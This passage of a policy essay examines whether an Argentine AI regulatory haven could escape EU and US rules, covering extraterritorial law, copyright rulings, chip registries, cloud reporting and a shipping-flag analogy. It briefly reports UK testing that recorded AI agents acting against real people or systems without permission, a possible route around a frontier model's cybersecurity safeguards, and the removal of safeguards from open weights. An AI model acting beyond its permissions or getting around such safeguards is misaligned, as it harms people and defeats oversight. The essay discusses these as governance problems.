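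Europe had few frontier developers to lose, and it kept the duties that such developers face. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* explains that the Act's enforcement framework came into operation on 2 August 2026, within days of the postponement. If the EU had mainly been trying to keep or attract frontier developers, it would have postponed their duties instead. Competitive pressure did weaken rules in this case, but it came from slow growth and the American example.

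Fear of losing investment more clearly influenced policy in Britain. After Brexit, Boris Johnson's government sought economic benefits from lighter technology rules than the EU's, according to Ritchie and colleagues. A later government promised a law on the most powerful models and then delayed it, partly because ministers worried that prescriptive rules would deter investment, as Abiri acknowledges.

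None of these governments was responding to Argentina. They compared themselves with the United States, China or each other, and most of their decisions came before Milei's offer. A small haven is therefore more likely to give an argument to people who already want lighter rules than to start a race by itself.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri's target is the wider belief that a country must give up safety rules to win a race for AI. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

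1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than weak rules take away.

He counters the first by citing the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and copying an advance costs less than making it. A country that sacrificed safety for speed would therefore lose its lead and still face the dangers.

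On the second, he argues that the design of rules matters more than their number. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress increased its funding and set deadlines. He concedes that bad rules can be very expensive, citing estimates that the Dodd-Frank banking law cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

On the third, he thinks deregulation would make propaganda and cyberattacks easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually leave people unable to control very capable systems. He uses the term "mutually assured deregulation" because if every country deregulates in the expectation that the others will, all of them become less safe.

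The best reply to Abiri uses his own evidence. If rivals can match a new ability within months, one country's strict rules can't keep that ability out of the world for long. His argument therefore supports common rules across countries better than it supports strict rules in one country. He blames the idea of a race for preventing common rules, but a government that agrees with him still has to decide what to do if others keep racing.

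A short lead can also be valuable. According to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, open models match a closed model's new abilities after about six months. Defenders can use that time to repair the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. If the leading developer is careful and shares its model with defenders, its lead may make the world safer. This is a reason to keep a careful developer ahead, but not to exempt it from safety rules, because the benefit depends on how it behaves during those months.

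Abiri's argument applies to a haven only indirectly. He asks whether a great power should deregulate to stay ahead, but Argentina has no lead to protect and wants investment. Argentina's likely gain is tax and export income, which doesn't depend on whether an American lead lasts.

### What follows a developer into a haven

A developer that moves to Patagonia keeps some of its legal duties. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and CEPS notes that this holds for the systemic-risk duties too. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

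The Act also covers a foreign AI system if people in the EU use its output. An Argentine company that screened job applications for a firm in Madrid would fall under it, even if the software never left Argentina. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the test as whether the results affect EU citizens, but the Act's test is where people use the output. The Act would not apply just because a French citizen applied for a job in Buenos Aires.

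A developer's home country can also keep regulating it after it moves to a haven, because states may regulate their citizens and companies abroad. The United States, for example, can prosecute an American executive for bribing an official in Argentina. Congress could write a frontier AI law that similarly covers American companies, their foreign subsidiaries and American staff wherever they work.

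The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a single model. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without detailing its national security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic linked the order to a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities and shut off both models for everyone.

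The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). While the order lasted, an Argentine engineer could not have used either model in San Francisco or in Trelew, regardless of what Milei had promised. But export controls determine who may have a model and set few requirements for how carefully a company must build it. They would also be harder to apply to a developer with no American owners, staff or technology, although no such company is likely to come to Argentina soon.

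A country's copyright law only partly covers a developer that trains its models abroad. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over its image model (*Getty Images v Stability AI*). During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about copying in training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain, and British copyright law did not cover copying on servers abroad.

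Getty still argued that Stability had brought an infringing article into Britain by offering the finished model there. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an "article", but rejected the claim because the model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks that appeared in some generated images. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal against the ruling on infringing copies.

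A Munich court reached a different result a week after the London judgment. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them, and treated the memorised lyrics as copies. On that view, a company may infringe copyright wherever it hosts the model, and training it in a haven does not protect the company. The place of training therefore matters much less when the finished model contains the work or produces it for a user than when the claim concerns copying during training.

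The AI Act is meant to close the remaining gap. According to its preamble, providers must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law no matter where they train their models. But a preamble explains a law without creating duties of its own, so courts may not let it extend European copyright to servers in Patagonia.

### Market access, chips and cloud customers

The simplest way to contain a haven is to refuse its products. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. For a company that earns a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing that market would be much worse than complying with any rule it could escape by moving.

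The Commission's threat to withdraw a model is effective only if developers believe the Commission would carry it out. It might hesitate, because European hospitals, banks and ministries may come to rely on the model and the US government may retaliate. Schwab and colleagues cite the researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that governments without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. World Commerce Review adds that Europe lacks the capacity to test these systems and will probably rely on American methods. Smaller markets have even less power, and Ritchie and colleagues say that Britain lacks the EU's ability to shape markets.

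Governments could act earlier by controlling the chips that developers need for training. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each country had adequate rules for frontier AI, and the countries that make advanced chips would refuse to sell large quantities to any country that failed the check. Belfield warns against a "compute haven", a place like the proposed Argentine haven, which would undercut other countries' security and their companies.

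His plan has four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets an identity number, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the largest cloud providers, would be enough to start.
2. Every holder is responsible for passing the chip on lawfully, and inspectors audit a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
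4. The participating countries refuse chips to countries without a certified regime.

A server can check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to reply to a coded message. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 10,000 kilometres from the server needs at least 100 milliseconds to receive the message and reply. A reply in 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may have delayed it.

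Belfield admits that chip controls encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and methods that need less computing. These weaknesses matter less against an open haven than against China. If each chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts, a 500-megawatt data centre holds about 250,000 chips. Nobody could smuggle that many into a site that the government was advertising to investors, and the owner would need new chips every few years to stay competitive.

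Politics is a bigger obstacle. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an executive order required American developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States, which has the most control over advanced chips, therefore has no federal frontier law for an agency to certify, and it might itself fail a strict version of the plan's test. It is unlikely to punish Argentina for lacking rules while it tries to remove those of its own states. Belfield also expects resentment from countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips and could see the plan as another division between nations that may have a technology and nations that may not.

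Checks on cloud customers would cover developers that rent chips. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report very large computing jobs, much as banks report suspicious payments. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the administration changed a year later.

Large training runs are hard to hide from the company that hosts them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A developer could split the work among ten cloud companies so that each saw only 2,900 chips in use, but linking distant sites makes training slower and harder. The bigger gap is that the rule would bind only American cloud companies. If an Argentine company such as Sur Energy owned the machines, it would report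 to Argentina's government, if it had to report at all.

### Models that never reach a market

A developer could keep its best model for its own use, and refusing it market access would then have no effect. The EU AI Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

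Yet internal models can do damage outside the company, as the break-ins of July 2026 showed. Schwab and colleagues report that, in ten rounds of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents acting against real people or systems without permission. California's SB 53 covers some of this risk by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. But if the developer trained and used the model in Argentina, California might struggle to show that it had authority over the work.

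A developer that kept its model internal would still need chips, and usually a parent company with other products on sale. The EU could demand information about the internal model if the company used it to build one it sold in Europe. A haven is most dangerous if it attracts a developer that can go years without customers because a government or a very rich backer is funding it.

Openly released models cause the opposite problem, because anyone can have them. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues give the rapid spread of such models as a reason to regulate development as well as release. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, people soon built many new versions, according to Abiri.

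The AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. If a company in a haven, with no European office or sales, published a dangerous model, the Commission could fine the company but might be unable to collect. It could also ask websites to remove the files, and European businesses would probably stop using the model, but criminals would keep their copies.

Chip controls can prevent such a model only before it is trained, since running a finished one takes far fewer chips. The main restraint is commercial, because frontier models cost a great deal to train and a company that gives its best one away has to earn the money back some other way. Meta and several Chinese developers have still released capable models, so it would be unwise to rely on this restraint.

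### What ports did about flags of convenience

Shipowners have used regulatory havens for a century. American owners began registering ships in Panama in the 1920s, partly to serve alcohol to passengers during Prohibition and partly to avoid American wages and labour law. Liberia opened its register in 1948 with help from a former US Secretary of State. Countries that depended on registration fees had little reason to inspect their customers' ships strictly.

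In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage, though it had no control over the ship's register. In 1982, 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships calling at its ports. Since 2011 the members have aimed to inspect every visiting ship, at intervals from about six months for the riskiest to three years for the safest.

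Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, and the members ban ships they detain repeatedly. They also publish a ranking of flags and inspect ships with badly ranked flags more often. This gave registers a commercial reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, both flags of convenience, have been in the best category for years.

About 9.5% of inspections under the memorandum ended in detention in 2000, compared with just over 3% in 2010 and about 4% in 2023. Losses of large ships have also fallen worldwide, from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to 26 in 2023, according to the insurer Allianz. Better navigation and ship design explain part of the fall in losses, and detention rates also depend on which ships inspectors choose. Still, the figures suggest that flags of convenience did not prevent ships from becoming safer.

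More of the world's fleet uses shipping havens now than in 1978. Port inspections contained one effect of the havens, unsafe ships in European waters, but they did not recover the taxes that owners avoided or persuade owners to bring their registrations home. For AI, the equivalent would be to let Argentina keep its low taxes and data centres while the EU checked every model that entered its market.

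Several things that made port inspection work have no counterpart in AI, as the table shows.

| Ships | AI models |
|---|---|
| A ship has to enter a port to unload | A model arrives over the internet, or stays inside the company |
| Nearly all shipping nations have joined the same safety treaties | No treaty sets technical safety standards for models |
| An inspector can see a cracked hull or a missing lifeboat | Finding a dangerous ability can take long tests and the developer's help |
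| A detained ship can't sail | Copies of a withdrawn model keep running elsewhere |
| Port authorities can act on what they find | Most evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied cannot |

Governments could change the second and last rows by agreeing on standards and giving their testing institutes the power to block a model, but they can do less about the other rows. Even in shipping, inspection fails when a vessel avoids the ports that enforce it. Hundreds of old tankers now carry Russian and Iranian oil between countries that don't enforce Western sanctions, passing the coasts of countries that would never let them dock. They often sail under false flags and with doubtful insurance.
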